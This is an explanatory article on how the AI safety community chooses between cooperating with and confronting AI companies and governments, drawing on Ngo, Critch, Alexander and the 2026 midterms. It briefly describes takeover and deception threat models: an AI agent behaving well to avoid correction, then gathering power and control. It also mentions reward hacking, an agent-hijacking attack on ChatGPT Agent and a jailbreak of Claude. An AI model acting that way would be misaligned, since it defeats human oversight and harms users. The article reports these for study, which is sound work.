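# Cooperative and adversarial strategies in the AI safety community, and how outsiders see them

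## What counts as cooperation and confrontation in AI safety

The AI safety community is the network of researchers, advocates, funders and officials who work mainly on catastrophic risks from advanced AI and share many institutions and funding sources. Its members broadly agree that the danger is serious, but they disagree, sometimes bitterly, about how to treat the AI companies (the firms that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind). They also disagree about how to approach the governments that might regulate those firms and the other groups that object to AI for their own reasons. For most of the community's history this was an argument among insiders, but by the US congressional elections of November 2026 it involved campaign money, street protests and attacks from the White House.

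### Who belongs to the community and what it fears

People disagree about what "AI safety" covers. On the simplest account, it is any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, including work on both biased hiring software and runaway superintelligence. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, find that this account fits poorly with how researchers and organisations in the field think and talk. The disagreements over strategy concern a narrower group, the people who worry mainly about catastrophe.

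That group is small. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts it at about 600 full-time equivalents in technical research and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. These are rough figures, because the analyst estimated each organisation's headcount from staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published output. One reader noticed that revisions to past years had all been upward and suggested that the technical count might still be 50 to 100 per cent too low. The group's boundaries are also unclear, as the list includes the AI Now Institute, which is better known for criticising AI companies over present-day harms.

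The community's ideas began outside universities. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and wrote about machines that might improve themselves beyond human control. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, established academics such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell later brought the subject to mainstream researchers, most of whom dismissed it as fringe until quite recently. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) credits the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with turning the philosophy into a technical programme. One of its five problems was reward hacking, where a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted.

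Money and recruits came from effective altruism, a movement that uses quantitative reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, trace it to 2009, when the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. The movement took up AI risk early, when few other donors would, and its donors came to dominate the field. Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, argue that effective altruists, longtermists (who give great moral weight to the far future) and people who study existential risk have merged into a single "epistemic community", held together by web forums, career advice, forecasting and prize competitions.

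AI safety funding is highly concentrated. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 digest that relies partly on guesswork, estimates that Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) donated about $400 million in 2025 and the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, about $60 million. Coefficient Giving is also the primary funder of Transformer, the news outlet that has done much of the reporting on the community, so that coverage is not wholly independent.

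Effective altruists object when others treat their movement and AI safety as one. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, says in AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that global health has for years received much more of the movement's money than AI has. His point is fair, but outsiders rarely distinguish between the two movements, and effective altruism has brought AI safety trouble as well as money. The worst of that trouble was the 2022 collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been the public face of effective altruism and was later convicted of fraud.

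For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024 what they feared from AI. The most common answer was a takeover by an AI system. In this scenario, someone builds a capable AI agent whose goals differ from its operator's. The agent may behave well for a time so that nobody corrects it. Because more resources and control help with almost any goal, it gathers both until people can no longer take them back. Seven interviewees accepted some version of this story and two rejected it. Others worried more about misuse, extreme inequality or a slow loss of human influence. Nobody from MIRI was available for interview, so the sample lacks some of the community's most influential pessimists.

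Those fears helped create the AI companies. McLean recounts that safety was a stated reason for founding OpenAI, that researchers who thought OpenAI too careless left to found Anthropic, and that concern about safety largely motivated Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Five interviewees thought it was probably bad that the three companies existed. The researcher Daniel Filan compared the situation to a world in which people deeply worried about climate change had founded the three biggest oil companies.

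The ties have lasted. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator that Coefficient Giving grew out of, works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Her brother Dario, the chief executive, now keeps his distance from effective altruism, AFP notes. Unlike most environmentalists who picket oil companies, AI safety campaigners often have personal ties to people at the companies they criticize. This is one reason why confrontation is harder for them and why outsiders doubt claims of independence.

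### Two distinctions that people confuse

People using a cooperative strategy pursue a goal by means the other party can accept, such as joint work, bargaining, concessions or persuasion. People using an adversarial strategy pursue a goal by harming the other party's interests or defeating it, through public accusation, protest, hostile advertising or electoral opposition. Both terms describe methods, regardless of the goal. Someone who wants all work on superintelligence to stop can use diplomacy, and someone who wants only a modest disclosure rule can pay for attack advertisements.

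People playing the inside game work within the institutions they want to change, while those playing the outside game put pressure on them from outside. In McLean's interviews, Filan described AI safety as mostly an inside game, in contrast to environmentalism. Four cases show that this distinction is separate from the one between cooperation and confrontation, though the two are easily confused because insiders have tended to be polite and outsiders loud.

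| | Cooperative | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Inside | A safety researcher works at an AI company | An employee publicly accuses the employer |
| Outside | A group negotiates a bill's text with industry | Protesters gather at a company's door |

Safety researchers at AI companies gain influence by being useful. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, published in late 2025, credits them with securing significant computing power for alignment research, the work of making AI systems act as people intend. But they also face some limits on what they can say publicly. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications, and that the prospect of failing this review influenced which projects people took on. Critics fear that the result is safetywashing, the use of safety work or language to make risky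 development look responsible.

Some employees confront their company by accusing it in public while still working there. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, surveyed six years of pressure by AI workers on their employers and governments. He attributed its successes to the workers' coherent shared culture and to the bargaining power they had because companies badly needed skilled people, who were in short supply. A researcher who resigns and then speaks out loses much of that power but may reach a far larger audience.

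The negotiators don't work at any of the companies. They offer changes to a bill, hoping industry will accept the rest, as advocates did with California's AI safety bills. The protesters offer no compromises and try to make a company's current course embarrassing or expensive. Activists rallied outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* a call for another protest that November, on the day the company listed its shares.

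The labels "cooperative" and "confrontational" mean little without specifying towards whom. Public First, a pro-regulation political group with money from Anthropic and Dario Amodei, spent more than $63 million on the 2026 elections, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The group was cooperating with Anthropic while openly fighting Leading the Future, a rival network of super PACs (committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates) whose backers include OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Whether someone is an insider or an outsider is also relative, since a civil servant who tests models for a government is inside the state but outside the company that makes them.

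### Four audiences

Different audiences also judge the same act by different standards, so advocates can rarely please them all. The four audiences that matter most are the companies, public officials, the general public, and rival critics of AI, who object more to bias, lost jobs, surveillance or the theft of creative work than to future catastrophe.

A safety researcher who joins Anthropic gives the company skilled work and some credibility. Felix de Simone of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to the development of more powerful AI, told Transformer that all the leading companies are running "the same race to the bottom", and on that view the researcher is helping one of them compete. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, sees organisations with ties to effective altruism as a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that pushes for tougher regulation. Most of the public never hears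 of the appointment. If the same researcher chained herself to the company's door, the company might well object and PauseAI's supporters might well approve, while Sacks would have something new to criticise.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* cites a Politico quote from a former Biden administration official, who said that Silicon Valley places effective altruists (EAs) one step to the right of Elizabeth Warren, a senator on the Democratic left, while the left in Washington thinks "EAs are the devil". Akshyae Singh, who trains people to make videos about AI risk, said the usual response elsewhere is "Who are you guys?"

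Officials are an unstable audience because elections replace them. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI included the kind of transparency rules the community favoured, but President Trump rescinded the order. In September 2026 the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense) was posting "Americanism, not effective altruism" online. Nolan and Forlini attribute the hostility to fear of losing ground to China and worry that a slowdown in AI would crash the stock market, concerns that even a very polite advocate would face.

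The AI safety community and its rival critics usually ignore each other. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorted papers from AI safety and AI ethics by how they dealt with the divide between the fields, and 95.4 per cent did not engage with it. Of the 163 that did, only 32 fell under "radical confrontation", which often descends into personal attack and was more common among ethics papers. Disputes tend to be milder in journal articles than elsewhere, but the count suggests that the safety community's trouble with the fields closest to it owes at least as much to not talking as to fighting. Two of McLean's interviewees from within the community made a similar point, saying that safety people had been too quick to dismiss concerns about racism, sexism and concentrated power on the ground that extinction mattered infinitely more.

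### Three opinions that polls run together

Campaigners of every kind appeal to public opinion, and they often conflate people's views of AI, of regulating it, and of the advocates who warn about it.

Two-thirds of American voters in NBC's November 2026 exit poll, cited by NDTV Profit, said AI would harm society more than help it. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found in 2025 that 72 per cent of the British public would feel more comfortable with AI if laws governed it, up from 62 per cent two years before. Neither question was about AI safety advocates, so a voter could fear AI and want it regulated while also agreeing with the New York Post that effective altruism is a "wacky cult".

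Coverage of the administration's campaign against effective altruism shows how easily the three get confused. Nolan and Forlini point out that anti-AI feeling seems to have grown since the attacks began, and cite a Politico poll in which 63 per cent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity. That is bad news for officials if they hoped to calm the public about AI, but the poll doesn't show whether they succeeded if their aim was to discredit the people warning about it.

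Agreement also differs from salience, which is how much voters care about an issue. In a 2025 Seismic Foundation poll, existential risk ranked last among worries about AI in every demographic group. People can accept that a danger is real and still worry more about their children's schooling or their electricity bill.

The midterm results are easy to misread in the same way. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* reports a poll in which 56 per cent of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, though more named corruption, the cost of living, the Iran war or immigration enforcement. The Week's *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* describes the 56 per cent as voting on "AI centers" alone. Residents of ten states also voted directly on data centres, and in 44 of the 45 completed counts they backed restrictions or rejected new building. Those campaigns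 focused on noise, utility bills and the local environment. The Center for AI Safety has a strong motive to claim these votes as support for its cause, which makes its caution about how much fear of AI itself influenced voters more credible.

The distinction matters for strategy because advocates can improve one kind of opinion while worsening another. Anton Leicht, a policy writer who opposes building a mass movement, considers expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation the community's two strongest assets, and worries that a badly run popular campaign could ruin both.

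### How the dispute developed

Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* and NDTV Profit supply most of the electoral and legislative dates.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2000 | Yudkowsky founds MIRI |
| 2009 | Ord and MacAskill found Giving What We Can |
| 2021 | Former OpenAI researchers found Anthropic |
| October 2023 | President Biden issues his executive order on AI |
| September 2024 | California's governor vetoes the safety bill SB 1047 |
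| August 2025 | Leading the Future launches with over $100 million |
| September 2025 | California enacts a successor, SB 53 |
| April 2026 | An attacker throws a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief, Sam Altman |
| June 2026 | Alex Bores, author of New York's AI safety law, loses a congressional primary |
| September 2026 | Trump administration officials attack effective altruism |
| November 2026 | Ten of Public First's 17 candidates win, as do at least 41 of Leading the Future's 48 |

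### Three positions and five questions

Those who favour cooperation hold that the people who build and regulate AI will decide how safe it is, so the best way to reduce the risk is to work with them, bargain with them and keep their trust. Those who favour confrontation argue that companies in a race will not slow down until law, votes or public anger pressure them to. Ngo (2024), in *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies*, takes a third position. He argues that the community's "structurally power-seeking" habits, which are actions that increase its power whatever the motive, provoke resistance. The community should therefore first seek legitimacy, which means outsiders accepting that it gained its influence fairly and uses it properly.

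Five disputed questions divide them, and on each there is now some record to examine.

1. Did the community's own conduct create its opponents, or would companies and politicians with so much at stake have fought it however it behaved?
2. When advocates softened a bill to meet industry's objections, did industry stop opposing it?
3. What did advocates win, and what did they give up, by joining groups with quite different complaints about AI to resist preemption, a federal law's displacement of state laws on the same subject?
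4. Did election spending buy either side more say over AI law, or chiefly a richer and angrier enemy?
5. Do protest and mass campaigning make moderate advocates look reasonable by comparison, or do they tarnish everyone who shares the cause?

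## The case for seeking legitimacy rather than power

Richard Ngo was working at OpenAI when he published *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* in July 2024. The post is short and rather abstract, and he offered it as constructive criticism of his own community.

Ngo begins by calling the community structurally power-seeking, a term that describes what its actions lead to, whatever the people taking them intend. His examples are that it raises a lot of money and seeks influence in governments and companies, as well as a say in the values that AI systems will have. It also favours people who already worry about AI risk when it hands out jobs and grants, tries to prevent the release of some research and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and recruits students, some of them still at high school. Ngo doesn't think any of this is sinister, and he says that nobody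 gets anything done without some of it.

He does think the AI safety community seeks power more than most advocacy groups do, for three reasons. Its members tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, and power is useful for almost any result. They also feel unusual urgency and responsibility, since many expect the rest of the world to act too late and conclude that somebody needs a central plan. And they concentrate on elites who share their motives, partly because the movement is young, its subject is abstract, and its founders worked that way.

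A group that wants influence to prevent a disaster and a group that wants it for its own sake will both raise money, cultivate officials, place their friends in good jobs and say they mean well. An observer who can't tell them apart may sensibly ignore the explanation and look at who ends up with more power. Ngo calls such reactions the world's "defense mechanisms", and says they explain hostility ranging from conspiratorial journalism to the growth of a movement for faster, open-source AI. He doesn't say that advocates should always avoid backlash. Bad publicity is easy to overrate, and avoiding it is often worse than putting up with it. But damage to a reputation accumulates, and people find it harder to think clearly about the facts once they have divided into "us" and "them".

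Ngo's third claim is that the "variance" of power-seeking strategies will increase, so the community could gain more than before but also lose much more. People who took advanced AI seriously before others did could gain influence easily because hardly anyone else wanted it. He argues that as more people come to see control over AI as an important kind of power, the fights over it will grow and attract people who are extremely good at winning them.

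### What he would have people do instead

Ngo recommends paying more attention to legitimacy, for example by informing the public and designing mechanisms to stop power over AI from becoming too concentrated. He thinks outsiders are much less likely to see these efforts as a grab for control.

Ngo also recommends caring more about whether decision-makers are competent and less about whether they currently worry about AI. He argues that most people stand to lose if machines displace them, and that capable officials will recognize the danger themselves as it becomes less speculative. Lukas Gloor objected in the comments that failing to take AI risk seriously is already some evidence of incompetence. Ngo partly agreed, but replied that people who do take it seriously usually lack the competence to act in complex, fast-moving situations, which he said tends to trade off against being good at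 taking very abstract ideas seriously.

Ngo later added a recommendation that he thought might matter most in practice, which is to stop believing that it is one's job to "ensure" that AI goes well. Someone who believes this has to worry about everybody who might spoil the plan, so she tries to control them, perhaps through secrecy or strict rules. They resist, which makes a good outcome look less secure, so she worries more and seeks more control, provoking more resistance. Ngo exempts only the US president from this advice, and isn't sure even about him. Ngo thinks everyone else should try to contribute things that make success more likely *if* the wider world cooperates. He expects that it increasingly will, because more capable AI will frighten more people into joining the cause.

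Patience is a good strategy if alarm spreads before the danger arrives, but a very bad one if AI systems start improving themselves too quickly for institutions to respond. Noosphere89, a frequent commenter on Ngo's work, raised the second possibility in reply to a later post.

### Pivotal acts

Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, had made a narrower version of the argument two years earlier in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (Critch, 2022). Some people in the community believed the best or only way to prevent catastrophe was for a careful team to build safe artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that can do most of what people can do) and use it to shut down everyone else's projects by force, though not necessarily by violence. They called this a pivotal act. The usual example was destroying the world's graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips companies use to train AI. Critch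 argued that merely intending such an act does harm, long before anyone can carry it out.

The plan harms the team itself. Its members start to wonder who among them might defect, which makes them hard to manage. If they ever acquire a powerful technology, they will feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors can stop them or defend themselves. The plan also harms people outside the team. In a follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch wrote that a company known to intend the destruction of all the world's GPUs would frighten its rivals, who would fear a drastic mistake and become more desperate to develop the technology first.

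The short post *Claim: Credible plans for a "pivotal act" may drive AI race dynamics* models that last point as a simple game. Two equally capable developers each decide whether to hurry. Hurrying causes a catastrophe with probability *p*, which gives both a payoff of −1, while the status quo is worth 0. The first to build a friendly AI gets *u₁* and immediately controls all other AI development, and the loser gets a smaller payoff, *u₂*. Suppose the total probability of catastrophe is the same whether one or both hurry, and each has an even chance of winning if both hurry.

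- If the rival holds back, hurrying pays only when (1 − *p*)*u₁* is greater than *p*. A high enough risk of catastrophe deters a sensible developer.
- If the rival is already hurrying, joining in yields (1 − *p*)(*u₁* + *u₂*)/2 − *p*, and holding back yields (1 − *p*)*u₂* − *p*. Joining is better by (1 − *p*)(*u₁* − *u₂*)/2, which is positive for any risk short of certainty.

The danger therefore no longer deters anyone once one side has started racing. The incentive to join also grows as losing gets worse, and a rival who plans to shut everybody else down makes losing much worse. The post's author used software for the original algebra and admits to not checking it carefully, but these two cases are easy to check by hand. The weak point is the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. If a second racer does add danger, joining the race becomes less attractive.

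Critch's case is easier to accept than Ngo's because it involves a plain threat. A company has good reason to fear people who say they would like to disable its computers, but much less reason to fear people who run a student reading group. Ngo extends the same logic to activities like the reading group, where it is surely weaker.

The two arguments both came up in the replies to Ngo's 2024 post, where readers disputed whether MIRI had once planned a pivotal act of its own. Its defenders said that it had wanted only the minimum needed to prevent disaster, not to replace governments, and that urging a government to act would hardly have put MIRI in charge of anything. Ngo answered that even if seeking great power for a good purpose really does differ from seeking it for a bad one, the difference does little to reassure outsiders, who can't verify it. Other people objected to Critch's position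 because they thought that if the community treats talk of pivotal acts as villainous, those who think one is necessary will keep thinking so but stop saying it, which would leave outsiders with even less information.

### Acting at scale

In *Third-wave AI safety needs sociopolitical thinking* (2025), the text of a talk he gave in Boston in 2024, Ngo argues that habits that had served the AI safety community well might now do damage. He divides the community's history into three waves. In the first, from about 2005 to 2013, people worked out the basic ideas. In the second, they founded and funded organisations. In the third, which included ChatGPT, the FTX collapse and government summits on AI safety, their actions began to affect the world as a whole.

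Ngo argues that each wave calls for a different ethic. Early thinkers needed to reason about consequences and ignore convention. Those who built organisations also needed firm rules against lying and manipulation, because they could always find a reason to bend the truth a little. People who try to influence national policy also need virtue, because politics has few bright lines and an operator can do great harm without crossing any of them. By virtue, Ngo means being the kind of person who does the right things for the right reasons, so that others want to work with you. The stakes are also higher in policy, since a failed gamble with AI regulation can leave the whole world worse off, while a founder's failed gamble loses a company.

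Ngo uses environmentalism as a cautionary example. He blames the movement for blocking nuclear power and says it thereby caused climate change, though he tells his listeners to take his more provocative claims at about 80 per cent strength. Noosphere89 replied that oil, gas and coal companies were already causing climate change. Ngo's comparison doesn't depend on the exaggerated claim. He worries that AI safety advocates could likewise obstruct their own goal, for instance with rules that make safety techniques harder to adopt, or with limits on open models that slow research into how AI systems work inside.

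Ngo's talk outlines what legitimacy might require. He describes two opposing fears about AI. Some people fear anarchy, in which anyone with a chatbot can make a biological weapon, and want central control. Others fear that a few officials, companies or machines will control everything, and want power spread widely. He thinks Democrats lean towards the first fear and Republicans towards the second. A regulator with a simple veto over new AI models would reassure the first group and alarm the second, so he wants checks and balances closer to those of a constitution, strong enough for both sides to trust. This is harder for advocates than being polite, because they would have to accept limits on the institutions they hope to run.

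Raemon, another commenter, pointed out that telling people to be virtuous doesn't tell them what to do, because it matters a lot which virtues they have. Other readers complained that Ngo's examples followed right-wing talking points so closely that they would drive away half the people he wanted to bring together. Ngo said some of the provocation was deliberate, but conceded that putting so much about environmentalism into a talk on AI was probably "a bit of an own goal".

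Ngo made a more revealing concession about Elon Musk, whom the talk presents as wanting to decentralise control over information. A reader asked how Ngo could fail to see that Musk benefits from centralisation, and Ngo accepted that he should have separated a political platform from what its holders really want. A more accurate, if rather cynical, description of the motive would be to favour decentralisation until one can centralise power oneself. Ngo had warned that nobody can take stated motives on trust, but he repeated Musk's without comment.

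### The OpenAI employee's advice

The most obvious objection to the 2024 post was that Ngo, who worked for a company trying to build what it hoped would be the most powerful technology in history, was telling that company's critics to seek less power. The first version didn't mention his employer, and he added a disclaimer after readers complained. Earlier, when he warned about the risks of campaigning to "pause AI", a reader had also asked him to highlight his conflict of interest. The reader recalled having grown much fonder of advertising while working at Google.

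Nobody seems to have accused Ngo of writing propaganda. One critic thought he sincerely believed what he wrote, but added that OpenAI keeps employees whose sincere beliefs happen to suit it. Another said that much of what Ngo called power-seeking was just people trying to stop him and his colleagues from acquiring far more power.

After the first complaints, Ngo also added a note to the post saying that AI companies are strongly power-seeking too, and that he focused on the safety community partly because most people already take the companies' ambitions into account. That explains his choice of subject, but a legislator still has to compare the two. If a safety group and an AI company both want more influence over the same law, people's existing distrust of the company is no reason to be harder on the safety group.

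Two years later, after leaving OpenAI, Ngo gave his critics stronger evidence than they had before. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization* (2026), he writes that prestige and closeness to power were a large part of why he joined the company. When he reread an old post about the community's reluctance to criticise AI companies, he found that he had voted against it, which he thinks he did because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. This suggests that his position influenced whose power he chose to write about, though it doesn't make the 2024 argument wrong.

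Ngo's claim that the community is unusually power-seeking also rests on impressions. A reader asked whether he was sure that it sought more power than the Sierra Club, the Fabian Society or the Anti-Defamation League. Ngo replied that he had said "most" advocacy groups, that nobody could be certain about such comparisons, and that he had named the features that set AI safety apart. He now added its rapid growth to them. Others denied that there was a single community. For example, the organisation Lightcone could not receive money through Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. Ngo compared this objection to an Episcopalian telling an atheist that he has nothing to do with the Baptists, a distinction that matters a great deal to insiders but that most outsiders don't notice.

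### When cooperation means silence

A call to cooperate can turn into a call to ask only for what the companies will tolerate. The 2024 post gives readers no clear way to tell the two apart, because any enforceable rule gives somebody power over AI companies. Ngo acknowledged in the comments that he regards most proposals for AI safety regulation as structurally power-seeking, since they make safety people the judges of which models are allowed, but he insisted that this alone doesn't make them bad ideas. Advocates therefore can't use the label to decide which policies to drop, only to notice a drawback they may have overlooked.

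Some resistance also comes from cost rather than suspicion. One reader argued that polluters would have fought environmentalists however humble the campaigners were, because nobody likes new costs. The same presumably holds for an AI company facing an expensive safety rule. Legitimacy might win over bystanders, but a company that stands to lose money already understands the advocates' aims and dislikes them.

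Will Aldred drew the opposite lesson from Ngo's third claim. He suggested that if the power struggles are going to get harder, the community could get better at winning them, which would be uncooperative but still worth pursuing to some degree. Noosphere89 later agreed, arguing that human survival might require restrictions on open-source AI that many people would bitterly oppose. But this advice assumes that a small community of researchers can learn politics faster than professional politicians and trillion-dollar companies can learn about AI.

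By 2026 Ngo no longer seemed to counsel restraint towards the companies. He now argues that safety researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic helped speed up the race they had hoped to make safer, and that the rest of the community let this happen because its members were terrified of publicly criticising powerful people. He writes that the researchers have lost "any moral right to try to gain power on altruistic grounds". He is more enthusiastic about the campaigns to pause or stop AI than about the rest of the field, mainly because their members have shown courage, but he doubts that they think clearly enough about politics to avoid accidentally concentrating power.

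This reversal is smaller than it looks. In both 2024 and 2026, he distrusts people who gather power on the promise that they will use it well. By 2026, he sees the people who joined the companies as the main offenders, and he no longer counts politeness towards those companies as cooperation with society.

### Whether attention brings division anyway

LessWrong, one of the forums that carried Ngo's 2024 post, asks its readers each year which older posts have held up, and posts from 2024 became eligible at the end of 2025. One reviewer gave Ngo's post a score of zero. The reviewer thought it had turned out to be almost irrelevant to what advocates should do, but did not dispute its facts.

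Through social sorting, Americans' party loyalties have come to line up with other divisions, such as religion, education and where people live. The reviewer holds that this has destroyed the conditions that once kept politics relatively calm under the American voting system. An issue can escape the party divide while few voters care about it. As more voters care, it will by default become polarised, unless the country adopts something like proportional representation or score voting, in which voters rate every candidate. AI safety people can't bring that about, yet they need voters to care if they want laws passed. Attracting the attention they need therefore also creates opposition to those laws, and being polite doesn't remove this trade-off. The reviewer limits the claim to the United States, which along with China is by far the most likely place for superintelligence to appear first.

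The theory is plausible, but the reviewer offers no measurements for it and is unfair to Ngo in one respect, because Ngo did see the problem. In his *Twitter thread on politics of AI safety*, he observed that Democrats and Republicans were already dividing over safety and acceleration and that the trend was hard to fight. In the Boston talk, he said he didn't know how to prevent it.

Noosphere89 offers a rival explanation, regretting most about AI governance that advocates acted too early, before ordinary people cared about AI, and so partly polarised the issue when they had little public support to gain. If that is right, timing and conduct matter as well as salience, and even an inevitable division could come later or be less bitter. Ngo's advice about competence might be more useful in a polarised country, where control of the government keeps changing hands and advocates can't rely on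 officials who already agree with them.

People in the community disagree about how bad polarisation would be. Some would happily accept the support of half the country now and wait for frightening events to win over the rest. Others think half is close to the worst level of support, because it is enough to make researchers feel important but too little to pass legislation.

### Whether anyone notices restraint

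Ngo has good reason to say that outsiders can't infer motives from the kinds of action he lists, since sincere and cynical groups do many of the same things. His own experience supports this. He recalls that Sam Altman once argued to him in person that faster progress towards AGI would help safety, and that he stopped believing this only when he heard of Altman's plans to raise enormous sums for new chip factories. If someone working at OpenAI could misjudge its chief executive for so long, a senator or a newspaper reader has little chance of judging the motives of a foundation in California.

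Outsiders won't necessarily reward a group for holding back. They might not notice, they might suspect a trick, or they might have disliked the group all along for some other reason. One reader pointed to the Gates Foundation, which has a great deal of money, wants other billionaires' money too, influences technology and lobbies governments. If groups like that can work in the open for decades, the amount of power a group seeks can't be the only thing that decides how people treat it. Another reader joked about a sequel in which society also has defences against people who seek legitimacy, including criticism of anybody who tries to persuade the public. The joke is fair, because a campaign to inform voters about AI can look like propaganda to someone who disagrees with it.

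A researcher at ACS, a small group that studies agents made up of other agents, gives the best evidence on this point in a reply to the 2026 post. He says that in early 2023 the group's members spotted several easy ways to make language models more capable, such as giving them space to write out their working, and decided not to publish any of them. He writes that "you get ~zero credit for steps not taken", and that the group had trouble keeping staff and raising money. He thinks it might have grown and made its members famous if it had pursued those ideas.

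He adds an awkward observation about Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher whom Ngo praises for his integrity. People listened to Kokotajlo's warnings because he had worked at OpenAI. If he had been more scrupulous and refused to join, he would have had difficulty getting anyone's attention. The writer is describing his own group's misfortunes, and funders may have had other reasons to pass it over. Still, by his account, the group behaved exactly as Ngo recommends and wasn't rewarded for it.

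Ngo replied that he hoped to influence a few leaders, whose example would make restraint easier for others. He also proposes that people make good conduct more visible by stating publicly which beliefs their big decisions depend on, and then saying so openly when those beliefs change or prove false. Ngo argues that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed an intention for Anthropic not to push AI capabilities forward, employees and outsiders would have found it much easier to respond when the company began pushing them forward.

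Commenters on *What just happened? A retrospective of AI alignment* (2026), the opening post in the same series, doubted that principles are much harder to bend than predictions, because people can choose whichever virtues suit them and already disagree about whether honesty means never lying or always leaving others with an accurate impression. One commenter partly answered this objection by arguing that once a community has settled on its rules, its members can't swap them for more convenient ones without somebody noticing, whereas a person who judges only by consequences can always say the evidence has changed.

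## The case for working with AI companies and governments

Ngo asks how much influence the AI safety community ought to want. People who favour working with AI companies and governments start from a more practical point, which is that a few firms own the most capable models, employ many of the people who understand them and control the computers they run on. Anyone who hopes to make those models safer will therefore eventually need something from the firms.

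A researcher who wants to know whether a model would deceive its operators can learn something by questioning the public version. To find out how the tendency arose, she needs copies saved at different stages of training, the training data, and enough computing power to repeat parts of the process. The model that matters most may also be unreleased, in which case an outsider would hardly know what to ask about. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic in 2026 and found that much of the company's recent progress involved models the company had never released, according to The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

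An AI company decides how much of its internal material outside safety researchers see. If its managers expect a hostile press release to quote their documents, they will have lawyers review everything first or stop sharing. Government officials behave in much the same way. An official who has a few days to respond to a worrying new model will call people whose advice has proved sound before, and is unlikely to call someone who last month accused her of selling out. She also has few experts to choose from, because the field is small.

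Access to AI companies' products can help government testers find security flaws. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes one case. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, had early access to ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, and kept testing it after release. Its team found two security flaws that at first seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The testers then combined the flaws with a hijacking attack, which diverts an AI agent from its proper task, and the combination worked about half the time. It would have let an attacker control the computers the agent could reach and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI's account flatters the company, but the testers found a real vulnerability that protests outside its office would not have uncovered.

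### The fossil-fuel comparison

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog *Astral Codex Ten* is read by many people in the community, defended the alliance with AI developers in a 2022 post, *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* He asks readers to imagine that Exxon and Greenpeace belonged to a friendly "fossil fuel community", whose members went to the same parties and regarded drilling for oil and campaigning against it as two branches of the same work. He wrote that AI safety already worked like this, since people trying to make AI safe and people trying to make it more powerful were friends and often colleagues. Safety advocates and their allies had supplied most of the $580 million that Anthropic had recently raised.

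Alexander's joke is at his own side's expense, but he defends the arrangement, mainly because of competition. He argues that a campaign to shame AI companies would do the most harm to those that respond to shaming, which he took to be DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If they slowed down, companies that cared less about safety, such as Facebook, would take the lead. If the US government slowed every American company, China might take it. He asks whether readers would rather OpenAI built superintelligence in 2040, Facebook in 2044 or China in 2048.

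A fight would also endanger the support the community already had. The companies were paying for safety teams and giving them the latest models. Most AI researchers outside the field felt neutral or friendly towards it, and Alexander feared that a fight might lead them to see safety advocates the way Texas oilmen see environmentalists. Friendly companies might also agree to temporary measures. He knew of a team trying to get them to adopt a common policy on publishing dangerous results, and Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had spoken of slowing down as superintelligence approached. Alexander thought the argument for turning on the companies was "pretty slim".

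He admits that he made up the dates, and that the answer might differ if the choice were between 2030 and 2060, because thirty extra years could transform alignment research. The argument depends on how long a delay would last and how much more careful the leading companies are. Their extra care looks less dependable now than it did in 2022. By 2026 the chief scientists of Meta and OpenAI were signing the same plea for a way to slow AI down, while Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier.

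Managers at a careful company can also use the race argument to defend not stopping, because they can always say it would be dangerous to fall behind. Alexander doesn't dwell on this use.

### What governments gave and took back

The community had one of its best early results in Britain, where the government set up an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025). The institute hired technical staff from the leading companies to test models, and several companies took part although no law required them to. Transformer credits the institute with inspiring similar bodies around the world.

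In 2024 the British institute and its new American counterpart jointly tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model completed 90 per cent of cyber tasks at non-expert level and 36 per cent at apprentice level. Testers also tricked it into giving answers that its safeguards should have blocked. The institutes published these results, some of them unflattering, but had no power to stop the model's release.

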